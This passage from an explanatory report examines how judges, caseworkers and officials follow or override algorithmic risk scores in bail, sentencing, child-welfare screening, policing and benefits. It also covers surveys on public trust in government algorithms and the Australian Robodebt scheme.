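In most places a score and a recommendation arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. In Kentucky they came separately. A pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's booking, described the case and could mention the risk level. From March 2011 this level came from a checklist of twelve questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives the full list. A new charge while another is pending counts 7 points. A misdemeanour conviction, an earlier missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse count 2 each. A defendant with all four has 13 points and is "moderate" risk. One felony conviction would raise the total to 14, which is "high" risk. The officer gave the judge the level without the points.

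A state law introduced the advice against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. It did not change the scoring and gave no advice on high-risk defendants. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting bail without money in only 32 per cent. Albright estimates that a threshold matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than scores below 14.

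High-risk defendants are the comparison group, because the advice on them did not change. Relative to this group, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to get bail without money, up from 31 per cent. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law the rates for both groups would have changed by the same amount. The rates did move together in the few months of records before the law.

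Albright also examined the line between 13 and 14 points, where the label changes from moderate to high. After the law, defendants just below the line got bail without money 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Part of this gap came from the label change and from the greater likelihood of a felony conviction above the line. Both were also present before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the advice, a large effect given that judges granted such bail to only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points.

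The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been reacting to a score they had never used. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice doesn't. Judges reacted to that label nearly as strongly before the law as after it, which implies that they were already using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the rest gives the increase of 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The law also had a clear effect on people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom the label could have given a judge no new information.

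Judges could depart from the advice by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", and they often did. If the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money was 31 per cent before the law and rose by 15 percentage points afterwards, judges were still rejecting the advice in more than half of these cases.

The effect on the jails was smaller still. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent. Money bail probably explains the gap between 15 points and four. Many defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and been released anyway, while judges may have kept requiring money from those who could not pay and had the most to gain.

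In a 2024 version of the study, Albright also found that the advice helped Black defendants less than white defendants with identical scores. Kentucky used the same formula everywhere, and the gap arose mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less inclined to follow the advice.

Taking advice away may matter as much as adding it. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose release rate fell by half after its software stopped recommending release for detained immigrants. However, the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the effect of the advice can't be separated from that of the score, as it can in Kentucky's case.

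### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have more to weigh when sentencing than when setting bail. In the early 2000s, Virginia added two risk tools to its sentencing guidelines. One recommended diversion from jail or prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The other allowed longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the cut-offs in both tools to see whether judges paid attention to them.

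Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders who scored just above a separate cut-off got sentences about 34 per cent longer than those just below it. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion.

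Judges departed from the tool's advice in a consistent pattern, most clearly by age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. After the tool was introduced, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. Using a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as suggesting "alternative objectives".

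Judges also departed from the advice in ways that are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards people who were married or employed, and harsher towards Black defendants. Racial gaps in sentencing did not detectably change across the state, but they widened in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

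Overall, the tool redistributed punishment without reducing it. The share of nonviolent offenders who were locked up stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This is partly because judges were lenient towards the young, which set aside one of the tool's strongest predictors. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even a formula that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended. They also found no evidence that prison had made high-risk people more likely to commit crimes, which would have cancelled the benefit of locking them up.

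The tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum, yet sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. Judges told the researchers that they face far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low score may have let them be lenient with less fear of blame. Stevenson and Doleac offer this explanation as a guess and call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in the 1988 presidential campaign.

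The nonviolent tool's scores influenced sentences less and less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges did not find them useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline as reassurance for those who fear that judges will come to rely on machines. Both readings are reasonable, but the records do not show why the influence faded. New judges may have missed the launch training, or prosecutors may have stopped using the scores in plea bargains. One state's experience with a simple points system also may not apply to tools that officials find more impressive.

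### Overrides that leave no trace

Court records contain the score that reached the judge. They don't show how it was produced, and officials can influence it at that stage. For *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. Much of the work took place in Virginia, where officers fill in a different tool, used for bail, by interviewing defendants in jail.

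These officers may replace the tool's recommendation with their own if they give written reasons, but state guidelines tell them not to do so in more than 15 per cent of cases. One officer ignored the limit so freely that the state asked him about it, though it did not punish him. Others avoided the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note for the court on "aggravating" circumstances.

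Some officers changed the inputs. Employment and drug history affect the score, and both leave room for interpretation. Within one office, one officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment and another required 30. An officer elsewhere described going back to such answers when a defendant was on the edge between two recommendations, to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The officer added that this seldom made a difference, and interviews can't establish how common the practice is. Where it happens, a judge who appears to agree with the formula may be agreeing with the officer who filled it in, and the official override rate will be too low.

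Several officers recommended detention whatever the score because they feared blame. One did so in every rape case and explained that he would rather have the judge overrule him than have people say that pretrial services had let the man go. After tense exchanges with prosecutors, one agency began printing a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations were computer-generated and did not represent anyone's opinion.

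Kentucky has closed off some of these routes by adopting a tool that needs no interview and calculating the scores in state-run call centres. Its officers still write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and history, which can also influence judges. Riley points out that strict control has a drawback, since an officer's judgement may be most useful in unusual cases that the tool's data hardly cover.

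### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send an investigator. At the top of the scale, an investigation is the default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to depart from it. For a time, the software calculated some of the inputs wrongly, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. This fault created an accidental test of how screeners respond to wrong scores.

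In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the risk scores shown to screeners with the correct scores. On average, screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Calibrated trust requires this pattern, though the screeners did not catch every mistake.

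This contrasts with the error in Lamonte Mims's file in San Francisco, which neither the judge nor the prosecutor caught, and with the online experiment in which people followed random scores as readily as real ones. The screeners could check the number against the caller's account and much of the family's history, which they could look up themselves. But information alone may not be enough. Albright cites research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl on arithmetical mistakes in sentencing guidelines, which found that wrongly high or low recommendations changed judges' sentences.

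In another study of the same hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined racial disparities. Had the county followed the algorithm alone, the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have differed by 20 per cent, and the screeners' decisions reduced that gap to 9 per cent. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The narrower gap is an improvement if the scores overstated the danger to Black children, which is plausible because such a tool learns from records of contact with public agencies, and poor families have more such contact.

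In Virginia's courts, by contrast, departures tended to work against Black defendants. An override can narrow or widen a racial gap, depending on whether the official or the formula treats the groups more unequally, so neither the county's result nor the state's can be assumed to hold in the other.

### Tools that officials almost never contradict

Since 2007, police in Spain have used a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish nonprofit, officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

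From 2014, counsellors in Poland's job centres asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and software sorted the person into one of three profiles. People in the third profile could get very little help. Counsellors could change the result, but did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz. Critics of the system said this was because counsellors had no time to reconsider, feared trouble with their superiors, and believed that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019.

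Such figures suggest automation bias but don't prove it, because neither shows how often officials had evidence that the result was wrong. Counts of the tool's failures are also hard to interpret. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. But most women in the system receive those ratings, so many killings would be among them even if the tool ranked risk fairly well. A better test would be whether the officers who raised a level were right to do so, and whether others had reason to raise it and didn't.

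### Why override rates differ so much

The figures below measure slightly different things, and the Kentucky figure is estimated from before-and-after changes. In the Wisconsin trial, a judge went against the advice in just over 30 per cent of cases, which is in the middle of the range.

| Officials | How often they depart from the advice | What departing involves | What else they have to go on |
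|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% of advice to release, 54% of advice to detain | Nothing; any reason will do | Written report, brief video hearing |
| Bail judges, Kentucky | More than half of advice against money bail | A few words by phone | An officer's account by phone |
| Sentencing judges, Virginia | More than half of advice to divert | Judges keep final authority | A full criminal case |
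| Pretrial officers, Virginia | No more than 15% under state guidelines | Written reasons, possible questions from the state | Their own interview with the defendant |
| Police, Spain | About 5% | Officers can only raise the risk level | The victim's report |
| Job counsellors, Poland | About 0.6% | Possible trouble with superiors | The interview that produces the profile |

This pattern is best explained by how difficult or risky it is for officials to depart from the advice. No supervisor reviews a judge's individual bail decisions, and in Kentucky judges needed only two words to reject the advice. Police officers and job counsellors work in hierarchies, where they may have to justify a departure. The election study supports this explanation, since judges followed advice to detain more closely when a bad release could lose them their seat. Allegheny's screeners are the exception, because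 they departed from wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor. A moderate obstacle therefore need not stop people who have good grounds for disagreeing.

How often officials override a tool also depends on where its information comes from. Allegheny's score was calculated from databases, and the screener then heard a caller describe something the databases did not contain. In Spain and Poland, officials supplied the answers that produced the result, so it already reflected much of what they knew and left them less to disagree with. An official who did disagree could sometimes change an answer instead of the result, as some of Riley's officers did. Officials may therefore have considerable influence on results even when they rarely override them.

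The records give only limited support to the popular explanation that officials follow a tool's advice because of heavy workloads. Kentucky's judges made decisions in a few minutes, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city spent less than five minutes on a hearing, yet both often departed from the advice. People short of time do whatever comes most easily. For a judge who has set bail for years, that may be setting her usual amount for the charge. Polish counsellors had no such habit, because the three profiles did not exist before the software.

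There is less evidence on training. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had learned how the scoring worked, and 90 per cent of them still did worse than the algorithm. In the Pakistani trial, teaching judges what a tool was good for changed how they used it, but no study of deployed risk scores isolates the effect of training in the same way. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who later missed court or were arrested, including facts about them that the score leaves out. Judges might learn from these reports that an out-of-state address means little.

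## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Judges and caseworkers decide how much weight to give an algorithm's advice in each case, but the public has a say in whether a government uses the algorithm. In surveys, whether people say they would accept an algorithm depends heavily on the task described and on what they imagine would happen without it.

### Assisting and deciding

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults, "How much of a role do you think artificial intelligence (AI) should play" in various areas. About 2,500 people answered each item. The figures are percentages.

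| Area | Big role | Small role | No role at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |

Seventy per cent of respondents would give AI some role in looking for benefit fraud, and 27 per cent would give it one in governing. A search for fraud produces a list that somebody can check, while "making decisions" describes the final step. But the items also differ in subject, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the machine's role.

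Two other items in the survey show the same pattern less starkly. When some respondents imagined learning that AI had recommended the treatment their doctor gave them, 45 per cent said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them. When the same people imagined that an AI program would decide on their loan application, a larger share, 57 per cent, said they would feel more negative about applying.

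Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Yet 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024.

Health polls show a similar preference. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults and found them generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely opposed to its working without human oversight. Deciding insurance claims was the task that the fewest people would give it. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 81 per cent wanted a human and AI to read medical scans together rather than AI alone, even when told that AI could do better than humans, according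 to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Some respondents may value a human's involvement for its own sake, while others may assume that two readers always do better than one, which the 106 experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues don't support.

The National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2024), a December 2024 poll of 1,000 registered voters, reports the most favourable answers on courts. Pollsters told respondents that some court systems were considering AI "to increase their efficiency", then asked whether their state's courts should use it for particular goals. Seventy-one per cent said yes to explaining legal jargon, 64 per cent to translating documents, 64 per cent to transcribing hearings and 63 per cent to answering common questions through a chatbot. The question mentioned a benefit but no risks, and none of the tasks affects who wins a case.

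People seem much warier when software helps with the ruling, even if the judge still signs it. Kolmogorov Law's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 400 Californians would be uncomfortable if AI summarised the filings and drafted a tentative ruling in a lawsuit involving their business. Fifty-nine per cent would trust a human law clerk to summarise such a case accurately, while 11 per cent would trust the software. This is weak evidence, since a law firm ran the poll online and announced it in a press release. But it fits the wider pattern, and it suggests that "assisting" is too broad a word to use in a poll.

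### How much human involvement people want

Polls that offer "human review" rarely specify how much reviewing the human does. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports an experiment that varied this among 1,598 American online workers. Each participant read about a police officer deciding whether to order body searches of everyone in a small part of a city, a board admitting pupils to a school, and an immigration officer choosing where to settle refugees. One group read that a person made the decisions, and another that an algorithm made them and nobody could override it. In two other groups, a person made the final decision after seeing an algorithm's assessment. That person always analysed the case as well in one group, but only sometimes in the other. Participants rated the fairness and accuracy of each procedure from 1 to 7, without learning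 how any case turned out.

| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's assessment and always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.8 |

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that participants rated the algorithm combined with a diligent human highest and the algorithm alone lowest. This combination scored well largely because people expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy did not explain why participants disliked the algorithm alone, so they apparently objected to something besides mistakes.

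Respondents rated a human who mostly followed the algorithm about the same as a person deciding alone, even though the description said that the decision would usually rest on the algorithm. Poland's job counsellors worked in much this way, almost never changing the software's result. A government that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore satisfy most of the public even if that person does little.

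The best and worst procedures were only 0.56 of a point apart, about a third of a standard deviation, and all four scored above the midpoint. Most participants were men and most were graduates, so a national sample might have been less tolerant. Fairness ratings were lower for policing than for the other two settings, and people were particularly critical of police officers who decided without an algorithm.

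### Who is using the tool

People may also judge a tool by the agency that runs it. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans in the winter of 2021–22. Each read that either the local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool, which would either predict where crime would occur or look for misconduct by officers. All read that critics thought such systems might make errors and invade privacy.

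Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Support for the plan itself hardly differed, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both leaning slightly toward opposition. The researchers attribute the gap in trust to the sheriff's closeness to the community. Partisanship is another possible explanation, because Republicans trusted the sheriff far more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less, and most American sheriffs who declare a party are Republicans. Whether the tool watched the public or the police made no difference on average.

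Some participants also read that the agency lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully but hoped to have them in the future. This had no detectable effect on any of their answers. The warning was mild, and people who had read about errors and privacy may already have had little confidence. Still, an agency's competence should be among the most important facts about any risk tool, as the error in Lamonte Mims's file shows.

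In an earlier experiment, mentioning AI changed people's trust in an institution. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked people in 2020 and 2021 how far they trusted those in charge of various institutions "to do what is best for society". Some questions described the institutions as using "Artificial Intelligence systems". With that description, trust in police precincts fell from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, moving from trust to distrust. Trust in companies fell by 0.42, and trust in hospitals fell by less. Mentioning mindfulness training lowered trust in the police by only 0.03, so the drop was not a reaction to just any novelty.

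Mentioning AI slightly raised trust in government agencies. Collins and Jones speculate that this is because Americans trusted their government less than they trusted AI. The question also left people to imagine how the institution used the technology. In most cases "AI" lowered trust more than "machine learning" did, so a poll about AI in courts may be a poor guide to trust in a simple points system like the PSA. Respondents in 2026 are more likely to picture a chatbot.

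### Who gains and who loses

Most polls ask about AI on its own, but an agency has to choose between an algorithm and an alternative, and naming the alternative can change people's answers. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents in November 2021. They described a school district that could not afford tutors for every pupil who needed one. The district was considering replacing its current method of choosing pupils with a model that predicted who would have to repeat ninth grade, the first year of high school.

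Sixty-three per cent of the parents thought the model fairer than the existing method. When it was compared with other options, 81 per cent preferred it to a lottery weighted towards needier pupils, 61 per cent preferred it to a simple rule, and a little over half preferred it to school counsellors' judgement or to requests from parents. These parents were ready to let an algorithm choose who got tutoring, though hardly anyone in the Rutgers poll would let one decide on parole. Much of the difference may be because tutoring is a benefit while parole involves someone's liberty, but the parents had also been told what the alternative to the model would be.

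Nearly all the parents wanted tutors to go to the neediest pupils, and their reasons for supporting or opposing the algorithm had a lot to do with the kind of knowledge they respected. Supporters thought it would find children whose parents don't ask for help, while opponents thought it missed what people can see. As one parent put it, "The predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on. A person does." Among parents with a college degree, 70 per cent thought the model fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. So did 62 per cent of liberals and 32 per cent of conservatives. Race made little consistent difference.

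The parents then learned that, after a year, the district had noticed a fault in the model. It rated children who had often changed schools as low need, because it lacked their old grades and test scores, and many of these children came from poorer families. Now 43 per cent said the district should use the model, whereas 63 per cent had first thought it fairer. The gap slightly overstates the change in opinion, because the two questions differed. Among parents who had first thought the model fairer, 37 per cent now recommended against it.

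The parents closest to the harm were the most likely to change sides. Those with no more than a high school education were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so than college graduates, and those with incomes below $30,000 were about 8 points more likely than those with incomes above $100,000. A tool that fails poor families could therefore keep the support of better-off families, who tend to have more influence over school boards. But the methods poorer parents preferred might not serve them well either. Johnson and Zhang cite research showing that schools respond more readily to requests from advantaged parents, and nobody told the participants about the faults of the other methods.

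### Using AI and learning about it

The polls give little sign that opposition fades as AI use spreads, as it would if people came to trust government algorithms simply by getting used to AI. Between 2025 and 2026 the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, according to Newsmax, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use grew as views soured. Trends like these can't show whether using AI changes anyone's mind, because other things changed too.

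In a 2023 field experiment, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers for a small job. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff assigned each worker to a better-paid or worse-paid task. Both tasks involved the same work, rating experts' comments, which were mostly favourable to AI for some workers, mostly critical of it for others, and about fashion for the rest. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers whether governments should use predictive algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole or food stamps.

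Workers who had an algorithm as their boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, but their views on government algorithms didn't change, even when an algorithm's decision denied them the better-paid task. Reading comments did change people's views. Those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using an algorithm to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read critical ones were 8 points less likely. Sceptics moved towards support after favourable comments, and supporters moved away from it after critical ones.

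Views on using algorithms to punish individuals barely changed, and parole and restraining orders had drawn the least support at the start. Raviv's earlier research suggests that people care most about human involvement when a decision could harm someone irreversibly. So a public information campaign might persuade people to accept an algorithm that decides where to place street lights, but would probably do little for a sentencing tool. The experiment measured online workers' opinions only a few days later, and arguments over a real scandal would be louder and more partisan.

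### The drunk driver and the judge's blame

People's general approval of a system may matter less than what they think after it goes wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this with a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the man then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides without advice. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise the judge, who either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to send the man to prison.

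The researchers used two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, designed to match the American population. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 (none) to 10 (a great deal). The researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and rejecting it would increase blame.

Respondents blamed the judge more when the judge had followed the algorithm's advice than when the judge had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the whole scale, or roughly 0.8 of a point out of 10. When the judge had rejected the advice, the increase was about 6 per cent. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm, and neither changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge.

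In March 2022 the researchers repeated the algorithm versions with a third sample of about 1,400 people. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could easily have been due to chance. The safest reading is that taking an algorithm's advice makes little difference to how much the public blames a judge.

The third survey also examined the reasons for blame. Some respondents seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had handed over the judge's own job ("they hold the office", one wrote). This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but that extra blame was very small, and this kind of analysis can mistake a correlate for a cause. When the judge rejected the algorithm, respondents who most trusted experts gave about 33 per cent more blame than those who trusted them least. To most of the sample, rejecting the advice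 seemed excusable.

### Why officials might still want cover

At least as far as the public is concerned, these experiments count against both parts of the claim that algorithms shield officials, namely that following the advice protects a judge and that rejecting it exposes her. A judge who had rejected the advice fared no worse than one who had followed it, so the public's penalty for a bad release against the advice, which McLaughlin and Spiess call Δ, appears to be close to zero.

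But judges respond to the penalty they expect, and few of them will have tested whether that expectation is right. The pretrial officer who recommended detention in every rape case was worried about what people would say, but he had no survey evidence of how they would actually react. He may also have been thinking of a prosecutor, a supervisor, a newspaper or an election opponent. Any one of these could end a career, and they may treat an ignored warning much more harshly than the average survey respondent does. An election opponent could also direct the message at voters who trust experts, the group that did blame the judge for rejecting the algorithm.

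The experiment compares judges after a death, when the defendant is already free, so it leaves out a simpler motive for following advice to detain. Detaining the defendant usually prevents the death, and any needless detention stays hidden, so the judge has no blame to shift to the algorithm. This could be why judges followed advice to detain more closely just before an election. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test blame for jailing someone who would have done no harm.

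### Secret algorithms and legitimate courts

The philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis (2022) argue in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that opaque algorithms threaten the legitimacy of criminal justice institutions, meaning their claim to exercise power. A court can be popular and still lack legitimacy. An algorithm can be opaque because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Purves and Davis argue that opacity makes these institutions less trustworthy, and therefore less legitimate.

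Suppose a judge relies on a score from a company that won't disclose its formula. If the formula contains a mistake, or counts something that should be irrelevant, the defendant can't show it and the judge can't notice it. The court may still be reaching good decisions, but it can't give the people subject to them sound reasons to believe so, and on this argument a trustworthy institution must be able to. Having a person make the final decision doesn't solve the problem if she can't explain why the score deserved any weight.

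The usual reply is that human reasoning is opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. Evidence from bail courts gives this reply some support. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number, and probably few of them could have reported doing so. With an algorithm, unlike a judge, anyone with access can at least change one fact about a defendant, such as age, run it again and see whether the score changes.

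That reply works better for complicated algorithms than for secret ones, because the test requires access to the algorithm. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, but a company chooses to keep its formula secret, usually for commercial reasons. Judges also have to give reasons, which a higher court can reject. These may not be their real reasons, but the requirement prevents some decisions that no acceptable reason would support. Publishing the formula, as the PSA's developers did, largely answers the objection. A court that uses a complicated model could answer much of it by letting outsiders test the model and requiring judges to explain how the score affected each decision.

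Purves and Davis's argument does not depend on whether the public minds secrecy, and the public may not mind much. Schiff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an algorithm's transparency and actual performance mattered far less to people than researchers had expected. Survey researchers often use "legitimacy" differently, to mean whether people accept an authority as rightful. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach draw on this work, which links a sense of fair procedure to obeying the law. A secret tool could weaken a court's claim to be accepted as rightful even if people still accept it.

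### What a poll can't measure

Public trust therefore can't substitute for an evaluation of the tool. The respondents who ignored the agency's lack of expertise would presumably have given the same answers about a well-run agency and a badly run one. In the Pew table, the most welcome use of AI was searching for benefit fraud, the use behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Distrust can be just as badly informed. A poll could find most people opposed to a risk score that would free hundreds of harmless defendants, because they imagine the alternative is a wise judge with plenty of time, when it may be a five-minute hearing by video link.

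Polls also measure stated trust, which is a poor guide to reliance. Many people have never considered the question. In the Pew survey, 19 per cent were unsure about jury selection. Nearly three-quarters of the Californians in the law firm's poll didn't know courts were using AI to help draft rulings, yet almost all of them said how comfortable they were with it.

Finally, national samples, such as a survey of 1,000 registered voters, include very few of the people on whom these tools are used, such as those who are awaiting trial in jail or whose families are under investigation by a child-protection agency. These people have the most reason to care how the tools work, and Johnson and Zhang's findings on parents suggest that their views could differ from the average.

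## Inquiries into benefit systems that were wrongly trusted

Most people who answer polls about government algorithms have never had to contest a decision based on one, but several hundred thousand Australians have. From 2015 to 2019, their government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. After a change of government in 2022, the scheme was investigated by a Royal Commission, which can compel officials to testify and hand over papers. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, so it could trace who knew about the errors and when, which override records rarely show. Regulators, auditors and courts have examined other benefit systems in the Netherlands and Michigan that wrongly treated people as cheats.

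### How averaging created a debt

Robodebt compared two records of a person's earnings. People on benefits reported their income each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported it to the tax office, often as one sum for the whole year. When the records didn't match, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person gave no acceptable explanation, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and recorded an overpayment wherever a fortnight's share was more than the person could earn without losing benefit. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview, which describes these steps.

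Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A person may earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A student earns $1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 16 fortnights of the year she has no work and receives the full benefit, $8,000 in total. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each, and someone earning $500 would be entitled to

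500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $300

The software therefore counts an overpayment of $200 in each of the 16 fortnights when she was out of work, for a debt of $3,200. The department added a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to $3,520. By the same arithmetic she could have claimed $300 in each of the 10 fortnights when she worked, but she made no claim then, so nothing offsets the debt.

If her employer had named the 10 fortnights, the software would have assigned $1,300 to each and found no debt. Averaging also gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. It goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the expert who studied averaging for the commission singles out students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

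Some people answered the letter by logging on and confirming the employer's figure, because it was their correct income for the year. They were not warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

### Staff who could no longer check

Human Services had been comparing the two sets of records for years, but a mismatch used to be only a reason to look further. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give exact pay details. For Robodebt the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace. The government expected the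 package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the saving depended on people dealing with a website instead of an officer.

The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It wrote to the addresses it had on file, although the debts went back about five years and many people had moved. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission called this alarming because it implied that 60 per cent of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The department never properly evaluated the pilot, and in September 2016 it began sending 20,000 notices a week.

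IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Robodebt therefore shows what can happen when an agency removes a human check, not when a human check fails. It is a poor example of automation bias, because the staff closest to the system did not trust it. In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts, and that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The department publicly called the claims incorrect, then introduced a manual check.

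Restoring the officers would not have been enough. An early version of the scheme in 2015 used staff instead of the website, but they too relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a person didn't reply. An officer who must apply a wrong rule will produce the same wrong debt as the software. The old reviews had worked differently because officers had the time and legal power to find out what a person had really earned.

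### Legal advice that officials set aside

The law based each payment on a person's actual income in that fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with this. In February 2015 a briefing told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging or legal risk, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

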